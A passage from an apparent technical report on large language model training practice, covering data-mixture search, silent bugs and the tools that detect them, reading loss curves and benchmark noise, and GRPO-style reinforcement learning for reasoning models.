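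In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, RegMix optimized for low loss on one collection of web pages and gave that collection 87% of the mixture.

A developer must also judge whether the losses it measures in pretraining predict the quality of the finished model, which Microsoft calls a fundamental open challenge. Developers could test this directly by putting a model from every candidate mixture through the later stages of training, but this would cost too much, so they rely on experience from earlier models. Cheaper experiments would reduce the need for that experience.

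Choosing sources also takes skill, but a developer can check the results. A search over mixtures can only weight text that people have collected and cleaned. Microsoft AI tests a source by giving it half of the mixture in a small training run and measuring the effect on each kind of loss. A program could run this test, but a person still has to think of the source and notice when the usual extraction tools have damaged it.

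Grouping the sources is similar. The two sources full of near-duplicates that misled Microsoft's earlier search were in the science data. A search that treated all science text as one group could only have lowered their share by also lowering the share of the other science sources. The team suspected the two sources after examining the loss on each source separately. That took diagnostic skill, although a program could produce loss curves for every source and flag the unusual ones.

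The sources also keep changing, which can make earlier results outdated. When two of Microsoft's datasets contain near-copies of the same document, the team keeps only the copy in the dataset it ranks higher. Improving one dataset can therefore remove text from another, even if nobody has changed the second dataset's share of the mixture. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAUSALMIX* that existing methods must retrain their proxies whenever the pool of data shifts, and propose including measurements of the pool in the fitted function. They tested this on fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. In pretraining, someone still has to judge whether a change to the corpus is large enough to justify repeating the search.

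## Finding silent bugs and numerical errors

Careful choices of data and hyperparameters help little if the training program contains an error. If the error is silent, training continues and the loss falls, but the finished model is worse than it should have been.

A bug can go unnoticed because training adjusts the parameters to suit whatever the program computes. Suppose an error hides every tenth token from the attention layers. The gradient is then computed without those tokens, and the parameters adapt to lower the loss using the other nine. Somebody could check an accounting program's totals by hand, but nobody knows in advance what loss a correct training program should reach.

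A model can keep learning even when its gradient is wrong. If a model has two parameters and a gradient of (3, 4), one correct step of plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η lowers the loss by about η × (3² + 4²), or 25η. If a bug keeps the optimizer from updating the second parameter, the step lowers the loss by about 9η. The loss still falls, at about a third of the speed, and an engineer who has never seen the correct curve has no reason to suspect a bug. Some errors can be almost invisible with Adam. If a bug multiplies every gradient by the same factor, the factor cancels when Adam divides m by √v, so the error may do no harm until someone changes the optimizer.

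### Where the errors come from

The data pipeline is a common source of silent bugs. In their first attempts to train SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, engineers at Hugging Face noticed that the loss looked noisier after they switched data loaders. The new loader read the pieces of each document in order, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. The team fixed this by shuffling the pieces beforehand.

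The loss calculation can also be wrong. Gradient accumulation splits a batch that doesn't fit in memory into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters. In 2024, developers found that widely used software did this incorrectly. According to AI Engineer's (2026) report of a talk by Daniel Han of Unsloth, a company that repairs and distributes open models, the software averaged the losses of micro-batches with different numbers of tokens.

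Suppose one micro-batch has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 3. Averaging the two means gives 2.5, but the mean over all the tokens is

(100 × 2 + 900 × 3) / 1,000 = 2.9.

The wrong method gives each token in the short micro-batch nine times as much weight as each token in the long one. The same weights apply to the gradient, so the model learns too much from short texts. The fix is to add up the losses of all the tokens and divide once by their total number. The error vanishes when micro-batches contain equal numbers of tokens, as they usually do in pretraining, where software packs the text into sequences of fixed length. Testing the code only on packed text would therefore not reveal the error, which matters in fine-tuning on answers of varying length.

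Silent bugs also arise in communication between GPUs, which must constantly exchange partial results when they share a model. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a configuration of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open training software, that failed to synchronize the normalization layers. Without such a step, each GPU uses only its own part of a sum.

Kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, can fail rarely enough to escape ordinary tests. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a run on about a thousand GPUs at ByteDance in which one kernel had a race condition, so its result depended on which of several simultaneous operations finished first. The bug corrupted a few rows of the embedding table, and only when certain rare token patterns occurred. At the first affected step, the loss differed from that of a correct run by 0.00001. An alert on the length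 of the gradient went off after more than 3,000 steps. Expert developers then spent five days repeating runs, changing settings and swapping kernels without finding the cause.

Rounding errors do more damage when they all go the same way, because errors in both directions partly cancel. FP16, a 16-bit number format, can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only even numbers just above that. A program that adds up ten thousand 1s in this format gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, uses a similar example to explain an unconfirmed rumour that training of the original GPT-4 went badly at first because OpenAI used FP16 to add up numbers from different GPUs. The arithmetic shows how such a sum could lose most of its value.

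A faulty chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Zhou and colleagues report that their monitoring system detected more than 21 such cases at ByteDance. A faulty chip can look much like a race condition because both produce wrong numbers intermittently. Repeating the calculation on another chip helps tell them apart.

### Why Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3

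Hugging Face lost a trillion tokens of training to a bug in the code that divides a model between GPUs. The team planned to train SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 GPUs for nearly a month. For the first two days after the data loader was working, the logs showed nothing unusual.

The first sign of trouble came at around one trillion tokens, when tests on saved checkpoints showed that SmolLM3 was doing worse than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same point in training, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and a poorer data mixture. SmolLM3's loss was still falling and its test scores were still rising, but too slowly.

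The SmolLM3 team had already tested each change to the architecture and data in ablations, so it turned to the training software. The most obvious of the few untested differences from SmolLM2's setup was tensor parallelism, which splits individual weight matrices between GPUs. SmolLM2 had fit on one GPU, but SmolLM3 needed two. Nobody had thought to test tensor parallelism separately, because the 3-billion-parameter ablations had used it and their results had made sense. But all the runs in those ablations were faulty. Comparing them could still show which recipe was better, even though every run performed worse than it would have with correct software.

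The team used SmolLM3's recipe to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model, small enough for one GPU, with and without tensor parallelism. The version with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower test scores. Engineers compared the weights of the two versions and traced the problem to the random seed. The two GPUs that shared each matrix had used the same seed, so their parts of the model did not start with independent random numbers.

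This matters because a network relies on random starting weights to make its units different. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights compute the same value and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical during training. In the worst case, a model whose halves start as copies has only half as many distinct units as its size suggests. SmolLM3 wasn't that badly affected, and Hugging Face describes the damage as inefficiency rather than failure, but the model was levelling off at about the same points as its smaller predecessor.

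A couple of lines fixed the bug by adding each GPU's number to the seed. With this change, the versions with and without tensor parallelism matched. The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SmolLM2's recipe and checked that it did better than the original SmolLM2 and worse than SmolLM3. The team had found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap, but restarted the run from the beginning, discarding about a tenth of the planned training.

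The quick diagnosis depended on records from an earlier project. Without SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints, a falling loss and rising scores would have looked like success. A team training its first model has no such records, but it can ask the developers of a similar open model for theirs, as Hugging Face recommends.

### OpenAI's summation bug

In April 2025, members of the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 discussed its training in a recorded conversation. *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the conversation, reports that the team wrote most of its kernels in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. In a few cases where speed mattered little, it used ready-made operations from PyTorch, a widely used open AI library. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* recounts that a bug in one of these operations, torch.sum, which adds up numbers, silently produced wrong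 results. The run also crashed once every hundred to thousand steps, which one speaker called "very easy to dismiss". The team kept investigating because it had a rule against leaving unexplained faults in a run.

*Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) adds that the engineers voted on the most likely cause, and that the explanation they had rated least likely was right. These accounts are second-hand, but the mistake is understandable, because code a team wrote last month is normally more suspect than a basic function that thousands of people use every day.

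Wide use is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, 74% of which had been there for more than three years. A standard automatic check, which compares a function's results on a CPU and a GPU, would have missed 96% of these bugs, often because both versions were wrong in the same way.

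### Comparing with a trusted program

To detect a silent bug, a tool needs some standard of what is correct. Engineers usually compare the loss with that of a version they trust, but the loss reacts slowly. Jiang and colleagues studied an old Megatron-LM bug that made the model select the wrong embeddings under tensor parallelism. The loss took 4,000 steps to differ by 3% from that of a correct program.

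Their tool, TTrace, compares numbers inside the model instead:

1. It runs a small version of the model on one GPU, using a simple program that the developer trusts.
2. It runs this program again with the inputs changed by about as much as rounding would change them, to measure how rounding errors grow from layer to layer.
3. It gives the distributed program the same text and starting parameters and runs it for one step.
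4. It flags any output or gradient that differs by more than rounding can explain.
5. To locate the bug, it feeds every layer the same input in both programs, so that an error in one layer can't spread to the next.

In two bugs that Jiang and colleagues examined closely, the errors were about 100 times as large as the rounding error. TTrace detected the embedding bug in 54 seconds, while comparing losses took 6 hours and 40 minutes. It also detected all 11 known bugs that the team had collected and reproduced, and it found three new ones, which Nvidia confirmed. The new bugs are better evidence of its value because nobody had selected them in advance.

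A one-step test can't catch a kernel that fails only after thousands of steps. TTrace would probably also have missed the SmolLM3 bug, because it gives both programs the same starting parameters, which would have overwritten the faulty ones.

OpGuard, the ByteDance system, is better suited to rare failures because it follows two whole runs. It requires their results to match bit for bit, which removes the need to decide how much rounding error is acceptable. Correct runs can also differ, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the result. Zhou and colleagues therefore fix the random seeds, the order of the data and other avoidable sources of variation. OpGuard then records a short fingerprint of the numbers at each major operation and reports the first mismatch. The reference can be an older release of the software, a run with one feature switched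 off, or a different training program that computes the same model.

OpGuard's developers report that in eight months at ByteDance it helped diagnose 20 bugs, including 11 that earlier attempts had failed to diagnose, and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. OpGuard needs a failure that engineers can reproduce, and repeating part of a large run is expensive. A smaller test of the same kind can prevent some of these searches. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a team at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that runs a short test every time it imports outside software changes and requires exactly the same numbers as before. The team imported changes 46 times in seven weeks.

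Silent errors also occur in inference software, which runs finished models. In vLLM, a popular inference program, one such error lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 on a test by nearly 30%, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, automate the comparison with a slower, trusted program. The two programs often divide the same calculation differently, so language-model agents read both, work out which parts correspond, and write code to line up their outputs. Ekka then calculates, for each part,

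R = ‖target − exact‖ / ‖reference − exact‖,

where "exact" is the reference program's output in high precision and ‖ ‖ measures the overall size of a difference. If rounding alone moves the reference by 0.01 and the target is off by 0.01 as well, R is 1. If the target is off by 0.3, R is 30. Ekka looks for the earliest part after which R stays high.

On a set of real errors, Ekka found the cause at the first attempt in 80% of cases, at an average cost of about $30 per error. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the developers of the affected software confirmed. Ekka covers the model's own components and kernels, but the surrounding framework caused about 31% of the 70 resolved errors that Gu and colleagues studied, more than any other source. Inference errors matter for training too, because reinforcement learning uses inference software to generate the answers that a model learns from.

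All three tools depend on the reference being correct. A developer who invents a new type of layer may have no trusted version to compare against. If the reference and the program being tested share an error, such as averaging micro-batches the wrong way, the comparison won't reveal it.

### Using rules instead

TrainCheck, a research tool from 2025, needs examples of healthy training runs instead of a trusted copy of the program. It records those runs, infers rules they all follow, and checks new runs against those rules. One rule might be that the program always clears the old gradients before calculating new ones. According to *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. It can learn only from the example runs, so somebody has to choose them and be confident that they are healthy.

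Gwardys's own tool, torchtest2, needs only a model and one batch of data. It applies 18 hand-written checks, many of them taken from practitioners' advice, and usually finishes in about a second. One check compares the loss before training with that of a model that assigns equal probability to every option. With MAI-Base-1's vocabulary, for example, that loss would be ln 200,019, or about 12.2. Another check replaces one example in the batch and tests whether the outputs for the others stay the same. It revealed a real bug in GCViT, an image model in a popular library. The model's predictions for one picture depended on the other pictures in the batch.

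To compare the tool with older checks, Gwardys inserted bugs into 191 models that he had not used to develop it.

| Check | Inserted bugs detected | Healthy models with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Run one training step | 0% | 0% |
| See whether the model can memorize one batch | 22% | 0% |
| torchtest, an older tool from 2019 | 40% | 24% |
| Monitor a short training run for known symptoms | 48% | 13% |
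| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |

The most common advice to beginners is probably to check that the model can memorize one batch, but this test missed more than three-quarters of the bugs. For instance, a model that ignores part of its input can often still memorize a few examples.

These figures are weak evidence about large training runs, because Gwardys chose bugs that affect the model itself. He also examined the 18 errors that TrainCheck's developers have published, and 15 were beyond what torchtest2 can check. They included data lost in transfers between GPUs, faults in distributed training software and compilers, and a data loader with the wrong random seed. He reproduced two of the other three, and torchtest2 flagged both. A developer can check a new layer in a second, but the most expensive errors are likely to be in the code around the model, which takes far more equipment and preparation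 to check.

### Which suspect to test first

When engineers have no usable reference, they still have to test possible causes one at a time. If there are twenty equally likely causes and each takes a day's run to test, finding the right one takes about ten days on average. Much of what an experienced debugger adds is knowing which causes to test first. If the right one is usually among their first three guesses, they will usually find it within three days.

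When the loss was noisy in SmolLM3's training run, engineers at Hugging Face remembered a shuffling bug they had found several years earlier, so they checked the order of the data and found the fault. Their instincts were less helpful when training kept slowing down. After fixing a storage problem, they still suspected the hardware, until they tested machines one at a time and saw the same slowdowns on each. They then reduced the planned length of the run from 3.2 million steps to 32,000, and the slowdowns shrank. The data loader had been building an index that grew with the number of steps, so no short ablation would have revealed the problem.

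OpenAI's vote and the five lost days at ByteDance also show that expert rankings can be badly wrong. Experts rank causes by what has gone wrong before, which works poorly for a rare fault in a trusted component. A tool that compares every operation has an advantage in such cases because it doesn't rely on a ranking of likely causes.

Some of this experience can come from written records. The tool that Zhang and colleagues used on PyTorch takes an old bug report, looks for functions that do a job similar to the buggy one's, and has a language model write a test to check them for the same mistake. This works because PyTorch's bug reports are public, but frontier developers usually keep theirs private.

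Tools and records help less when nobody suspects a problem. After Hugging Face fine-tuned an early version of SmolLM3 for conversation, its test scores were acceptable, but the model ignored requests to play a character, such as a pirate. A bug in the data processing had deleted the instructions describing the character from every training example. Fixing the bug did not change the test scores, so the team would not have found it from the scores alone. Hugging Face now advises developers always to try out a model themselves, even if its scores look fine, though this reveals a bug only if they think to test the behavior it affects.

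## Judging a run from loss curves and early evaluations

During a training run, somebody has to judge whether it is going well enough to continue. They rely on a few numbers that the training program logs at every step, plus tests of saved checkpoints every few thousand steps.

### What engineers watch

Training already produces the training loss, so developers can track it without extra computation. As long as the model trains on each text only once, this loss also measures how well the model predicts unseen text. When sources repeat, the loss may fall because the model is memorizing them, so developers also measure the loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Celerity, a family of models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters trained at the chip company Cerebras. Late in the longest runs, the larger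 models' training loss fell further than expected, while their held-out loss stayed on its predicted path. From the training loss alone, this would have looked like faster learning.

The length of the gradient, called its norm, shows when a batch pulls unusually hard on the parameters, though the K2 team found that it gives almost no advance warning of a spike. The parameter norm is the length of the parameter vector. Updates usually increase it and weight decay reduces it, so it normally changes slowly. A sudden bend in its curve may mean a restart loaded the wrong settings. Good and bad models can have the same parameter norm, so it doesn't measure quality. In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers also watch the load, which is the share of tokens each expert receives. This reveals idle experts, but an even load doesn't prove the experts have learned different things.

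Test scores are closest to what the developer cares about, but they can swing sharply between checkpoints. During mid-training of the 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*, scores fell at one checkpoint by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and about 15 on GSM8K, although the loss did not spike. By the next checkpoint the team tested, both scores were higher than before the drop, so rolling back would have discarded good training.

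### Why the curve is hard to read halfway

A high learning rate hides part of what a model has learned. Take the loss ½θ² again, and suppose that each batch gives the gradient θ plus a random error with variance σ². Plain gradient descent then never settles at zero. It keeps jittering around it, with an average loss of about

ησ²/4.

A flat loss curve at a constant learning rate is weak evidence that a model has stopped learning. The model can still be making progress in slow directions while jitter in others keeps the loss up. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts the loss from jitter to a tenth, so the total loss drops quickly once the learning rate decays.

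Comparing two unfinished runs is risky for the same reason. Falcon's developers chose their learning rate by continuing whichever run had the lowest loss after warm-up. Bergsma and colleagues tried the same approach for choosing weight decay. It worked early in training for a 3.3-billion-parameter model, but for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the run that led partway through did not finish best.

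They trace much of the difference in shape to how long a run retains old updates. With a weight decay of λ, an update fades over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing by the total number of steps, T, gives the timescale as a fraction of the run:

τ = 1/(ηλT).

For most of MAI-Base-1's parameters, the peak learning rate of 0.0002 and weight decay of 0.1 give 50,000 steps out of about 224,000, so τ is about 0.22. Changing the batch size changes the total number of steps, T, and therefore τ, unless the developer also adjusts the weight decay. When Bergsma and colleagues compared batch sizes at a fixed weight decay, the loss curves crossed. When they held τ fixed, the curves kept their order, so the researchers could identify the best batch size after a quarter of the run.

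Changing the data also moves the curve. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.7 on code and 2.0 on web text. With equal shares, its training loss is 1.35. If the developer raises the share of code to 70%, the loss falls to 1.09 with no change in the model. Something like this probably happened in mid-training of the largest K2-Horizon model. Its loss was 0.65 at the end of the first stage and 0.51 at the start of the second, which used different data and longer texts. The K2 team warns against comparing losses across stages. When the same model's loss rose between its two phases of pretraining, the team had also discarded the optimizer's state and restarted the learning rate from near zero, so the curve alone can't show how much each change contributed.

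### Comparing a run with a smaller one

An engineer could judge an unfinished run more easily with a picture of what a healthy curve looks like. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that smaller models can provide one. They rescaled each loss curve as

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E),

where x is the fraction of the run completed, L(x) is the loss at that point and E is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Every rescaled curve ends at 1. If E is 1.5 and a small model's loss is 2.9 halfway and 2.5 at the end, its halfway value is 1.4. A larger model that will finish at 2.1 should then have a loss of 1.5 + 1.4 × 0.6, or 2.34, halfway.

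Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and on computer-generated images, each for about the length that made best use of its compute. After rescaling, the loss curves of models of different sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another, which they call collapse. As the learning rate decayed, the rescaled curves differed less across sizes than the unscaled losses of one model trained from different random starting points. Dividing each curve by its own final loss makes this possible because it cancels some of the random variation in that run.

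A simple scaling law explains the basic effect. Suppose the loss above E is the sum of one term that falls with the amount of text, t, and one that falls with the number of parameters, p:

t^(−μ) + p^(−ν).

The most efficient length of training keeps the first term at a fixed multiple, r, of the second, whatever the model's size. Earlier in the run, at fraction x, the first term is larger by a factor of x^(−μ). Dividing by the final value gives

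ℓ(x) = (r · x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1),

and p has cancelled out. This argument covers a constant learning rate. For decaying ones, Qiu and colleagues needed an additional model of the noise in the gradients.

Collapse failed when the settings were scaled badly. One test with simple networks used the same learning rate at every width instead of following muP. The smaller networks finished with nearly the same losses as they had with muP, but their rescaled curves no longer matched. The scaling mistake was therefore visible in the shape of the curves but not yet in the final losses.

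Bergsma and colleagues extended the finding to language models trained with practical recipes. They got collapse when models shared the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter and τ. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, which differ in the last two, do not collapse. For their own models, dividing by the final loss without subtracting E aligned the curves best. The final loss is unknown during a run, so they choose the value that best aligns the new curve with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. They can then check the rest of the run against the smallest model's curve.

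In one team's first long run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the smoothed training loss rose visibly only after 90% of training. Comparison with a 500-million-parameter model showed that the trouble had begun at around 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of hardware, so the team didn't have to search for repetitive data near the end of the run. Engineers tried different batch sizes and measured how far each run departed from the reference. They traced the fault to the kernel that computes the loss, which produced a numerical error only at certain micro-batch sizes. After they fixed it and restarted from before the departure, the new curve followed the reference.

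The method can miss a fault that is present from the start, as SmolLM3's seeding bug was. If a bug raises the loss by 3% throughout, the final loss is also 3% too high, so dividing by it leaves the rescaled curve unchanged. A run can also depart from the reference curve for reasons other than a bug, some of them harmless. The larger Celerity models departed when their training loss began to fall faster than their held-out loss, and some of the shorter runs differed early on because warm-up was a different share of training.

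*K2-Horizon* applied the comparison at a much larger scale in 2026. The K2 team trained four models, ranging from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on 22 trillion tokens each. After the team divided each loss curve by its median over the last 1% of steps, the curves nearly coincided. Under Bergsma and colleagues' conditions, one would expect a looser match, because the number of tokens per active parameter differed more than eightfold, although the team had adjusted τ to compensate. The team made this comparison after the runs had finished, and the monitor that restarted training did not use it. The 7-billion-parameter model also matched the others despite its 43 rollbacks, because the comparison included only the training steps that led to the finished model.

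The shared shape can also help developers abandon poor settings early. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for it to models with 111 million parameters, then used it to predict the final losses of much larger runs with different weight decays. With these predictions, they could choose a nearly optimal setting after 30% of training at 1.7 billion parameters and after 10% at 3.3 billion.

### How much of a test score is noise

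Test scores need a different kind of caution because a test is a limited sample of questions. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

An accuracy of 30% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The gap between two such models tested on separate sets of questions has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a one-point gain is weak evidence that one model is better. Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions on which they disagree affect the gap. If they disagree on a tenth of the questions, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, which is still larger than the gain.

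Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next on the same questions. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that a model with a billion parameters varied by 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge over its last 30 checkpoints. To measure which tests are still useful for choosing between recipes, they define signal and noise for each test. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the group's mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean. They also trained 20 models that differed only in random starting parameters or data order. Tests on which these models varied more also varied more between checkpoints, so a developer can estimate the noise from the checkpoints of a single run.

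Most of the models came from *DataDecide* (2025), which trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. Researchers can then check, for every pair of corpora, whether the small models rank the two in the same order as the large ones. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree, and guessing would give 50%. *DataDecide* reports that small models can predict rankings on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and ARC with much less compute than on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Rankings on SocialIQA, which asks about social situations, were hard to predict at every size.

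Heineman and colleagues found that the ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between tests. Neither signal nor noise was a good guide on its own. When they used unfinished runs to predict the final order of the models, averaging each model's scores over several checkpoints improved the predictions at almost any point in training.

The largest improvements came from scoring the tests by the loss on the text of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, instead of by the usual count of correct answers. If training raises the probability of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in a million, the count stays at zero but the loss falls. The table shows how well models with 150 million parameters ranked corpora for models with a billion parameters.

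| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, loss | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
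| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average over 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

With the usual score, results from the small models were no better than chance for choosing a corpus for mathematics. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure at both sizes, so the figures in the last column show that loss on a small model predicts loss on a larger one, but not that the model with the lower loss will solve more problems.

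Rankings can also change with model size, even when the measurements are clean. For K2-Horizon, the K2 team compared three data mixtures. Scaling laws fitted to small models predicted that the best mixture at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst at 32 billion. The predicted gap between the best and the worst was only about two points on average, and the team did not train all three at full size to check.

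### Loss on private texts

Microsoft AI cites Heineman and colleagues' work in explaining why it steers pretraining by loss. Its other reasons are largely practical. Many difficult tests require a model to write long answers, which training software does slowly, and sometimes a second model must grade them. Measuring loss takes one pass through a fixed text. The program supplies the correct preceding words at every position, so an early mistake doesn't carry over into later predictions. Almost any relevant text can also serve as a first version of an evaluation, whereas good exam questions take experts several rounds of work.

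Formatting can distort benchmark scores. Answers in the MATH benchmark must appear inside a particular typesetting command, so a model may solve a problem and still score zero. The mixed line endings in MBPP cause similar trouble. A new data source can change a model's score by changing its formatting habits, even if the model learns no mathematics or programming from it. Multiple-choice benchmarks also require a model to understand the format, which models often learn only at a surprisingly large size. Microsoft AI says such effects have complicated many of its experiments and can mislead experienced researchers as well as new ones.

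The texts are private because test questions leak into training data. Copies of nearly every public test are on GitHub, often with solutions, so a developer who adds code to the corpus may also add test answers. Microsoft AI found that data meant to improve coding raised scores on tests of obscure general knowledge. The company filters its training data to remove all pages from Hugging Face's site and any text that closely overlaps with known tests, but says these filters are imperfect. Outsiders can't check its private results, though, and losses are directly comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way.

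A more serious objection is that a lower loss may not make a better model after reinforcement learning. The loss averages over every token, and most tokens in a solution are routine. Reinforcement learning needs the model to sometimes produce a complete correct solution to reward, and two models with the same average loss may differ in whether they do. The concern seems real, since Microsoft AI stopped lowering the learning rate at a tenth of its peak to benefit reinforcement learning, even though lowering it further would normally have reduced the pretraining loss. Loss is still a good way to compare similar recipes with little compute.

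### Whether to stop

A program can now calculate whether a gap between two scores exceeds the noise, whether a loss curve has departed from a smaller model's, and which unfinished run is likely to end with the lowest loss. Deciding whether to interrupt an expensive run is harder, because the same warning can have a serious cause or a trivial one.

Suppose a three-week run shows a small departure from what was expected after one week. Investigating would stop the run for two days, while continuing with a real fault would waste the remaining 14 days. If the investigation is sure to find any fault, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 2/14, or about 14%. A statistical test gives only the chance of seeing such a departure in a healthy run, so to estimate the probability of a fault, the developer also needs to know how common faults are.

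Suppose a test catches 90% of faulty runs and raises a false alarm in 10% of healthy ones. If one run in 20 has a fault, a run that triggers the alarm has a 32% chance of being faulty, and the team should stop it. If only one run in 100 has a fault, the chance is 8%, and the team should continue. A developer that has trained only a few large models can't measure how often its runs have faults, so experienced engineers estimate it from the runs they remember. The terms used to describe loss curves often lack written definitions too. Meta reported no sign of "saturation" in Llama 2's loss curves, but Bergsma and colleagues point out that it is unclear how anyone would recognize it.

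More records would let people replace part of this judgement with counting. Outsiders could use the K2 team's public logs of 58 runs to count how often a given warning was a false alarm. The counts would apply less well to a developer with a new architecture or different hardware, whose runs may fail for new reasons.

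## Running large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models

Developers have much less experience with large-scale reinforcement learning than with pretraining. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, under 4% of the compute it had used for pretraining. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which gives these figures, describes the methodology as still "more art than science".

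### From scores to updates

To make a model's higher-scoring answers to a problem more likely, developers usually use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives each answer an advantage,

A = (R − mean) / std,

where R is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all G answers to that problem. If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistaken step in a correct solution also becomes more likely.

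Writing answers takes most of the computing time, so developers use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model in training differs from the one that wrote the answers. GRPO measures this difference for each token with the ratio

r = π(token) / π_old(token).

Here π is the probability that the current parameters give the token, after the problem and the preceding text, and π_old is the probability from the model that wrote it. Training then maximizes the average, over the tokens, of

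min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The clip function moves r to the nearest limit if r lies outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. The objective stops rising once r exceeds 1 + ε for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for a token with a negative one. This discourages large changes based on one batch of answers. The original method also penalized the model for drifting from its starting point, but several large training runs have dropped that term.

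The formula takes only a few lines of code, yet small differences in the surrounding software can change the result. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a variant of GRPO in two open-source training programs with the same model and problems. Accuracy on the training problems peaked at 73% in one program and 84% in the other, and both runs then collapsed. They had already found and fixed a bug in one program's version of the algorithm.

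### Keeping the answers varied

GRPO learns only by comparing answers, so the answers need to differ. Developers track this variety with entropy, the average of −ln p over sampled tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. In an entropy collapse, the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step, so all its answers look alike and it stops finding better ones.

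Clipping can contribute to this. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability from 0.01 once it passes 0.012 in one batch. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which a probability can't reach, so clipping never restricts its increase. Common tokens can therefore become certain while promising rare ones rise slowly. *DAPO* (2025) introduced separate limits for increases and decreases, and allowed larger increases. Qi and colleagues used DAPO's upper limit of 1.28 times the old probability in their experiments.

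Microsoft AI found that entropy exploded if the upper limit was too high and collapsed if it was too low, so the team wrote a controller to adjust it. In a typical run, the lower limit is 0.4 and the upper limit starts at 2.5. After each step, the controller raises the upper limit by 0.25 if entropy is below 0.3 and lowers it by 0.25 if entropy is above 0.3, keeping the limit between 2.5 and 5. An entropy of 0.3 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.74. The controller worked better than adding an entropy reward to the objective. It replaces repeated tuning of the upper limit, although someone still had to choose the entropy target.

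GRPO's formula also leaves some large ratios unclipped. If a token from a wrong answer has become 100 times as likely since the model generated it, r · A is a large negative number and the clip does not apply. The formula was designed this way so that training could correct such a mistake quickly. But in Microsoft's runs, these cases sometimes made the gradient explode, so the team capped r at 50 everywhere.

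### Choosing problems and limiting length

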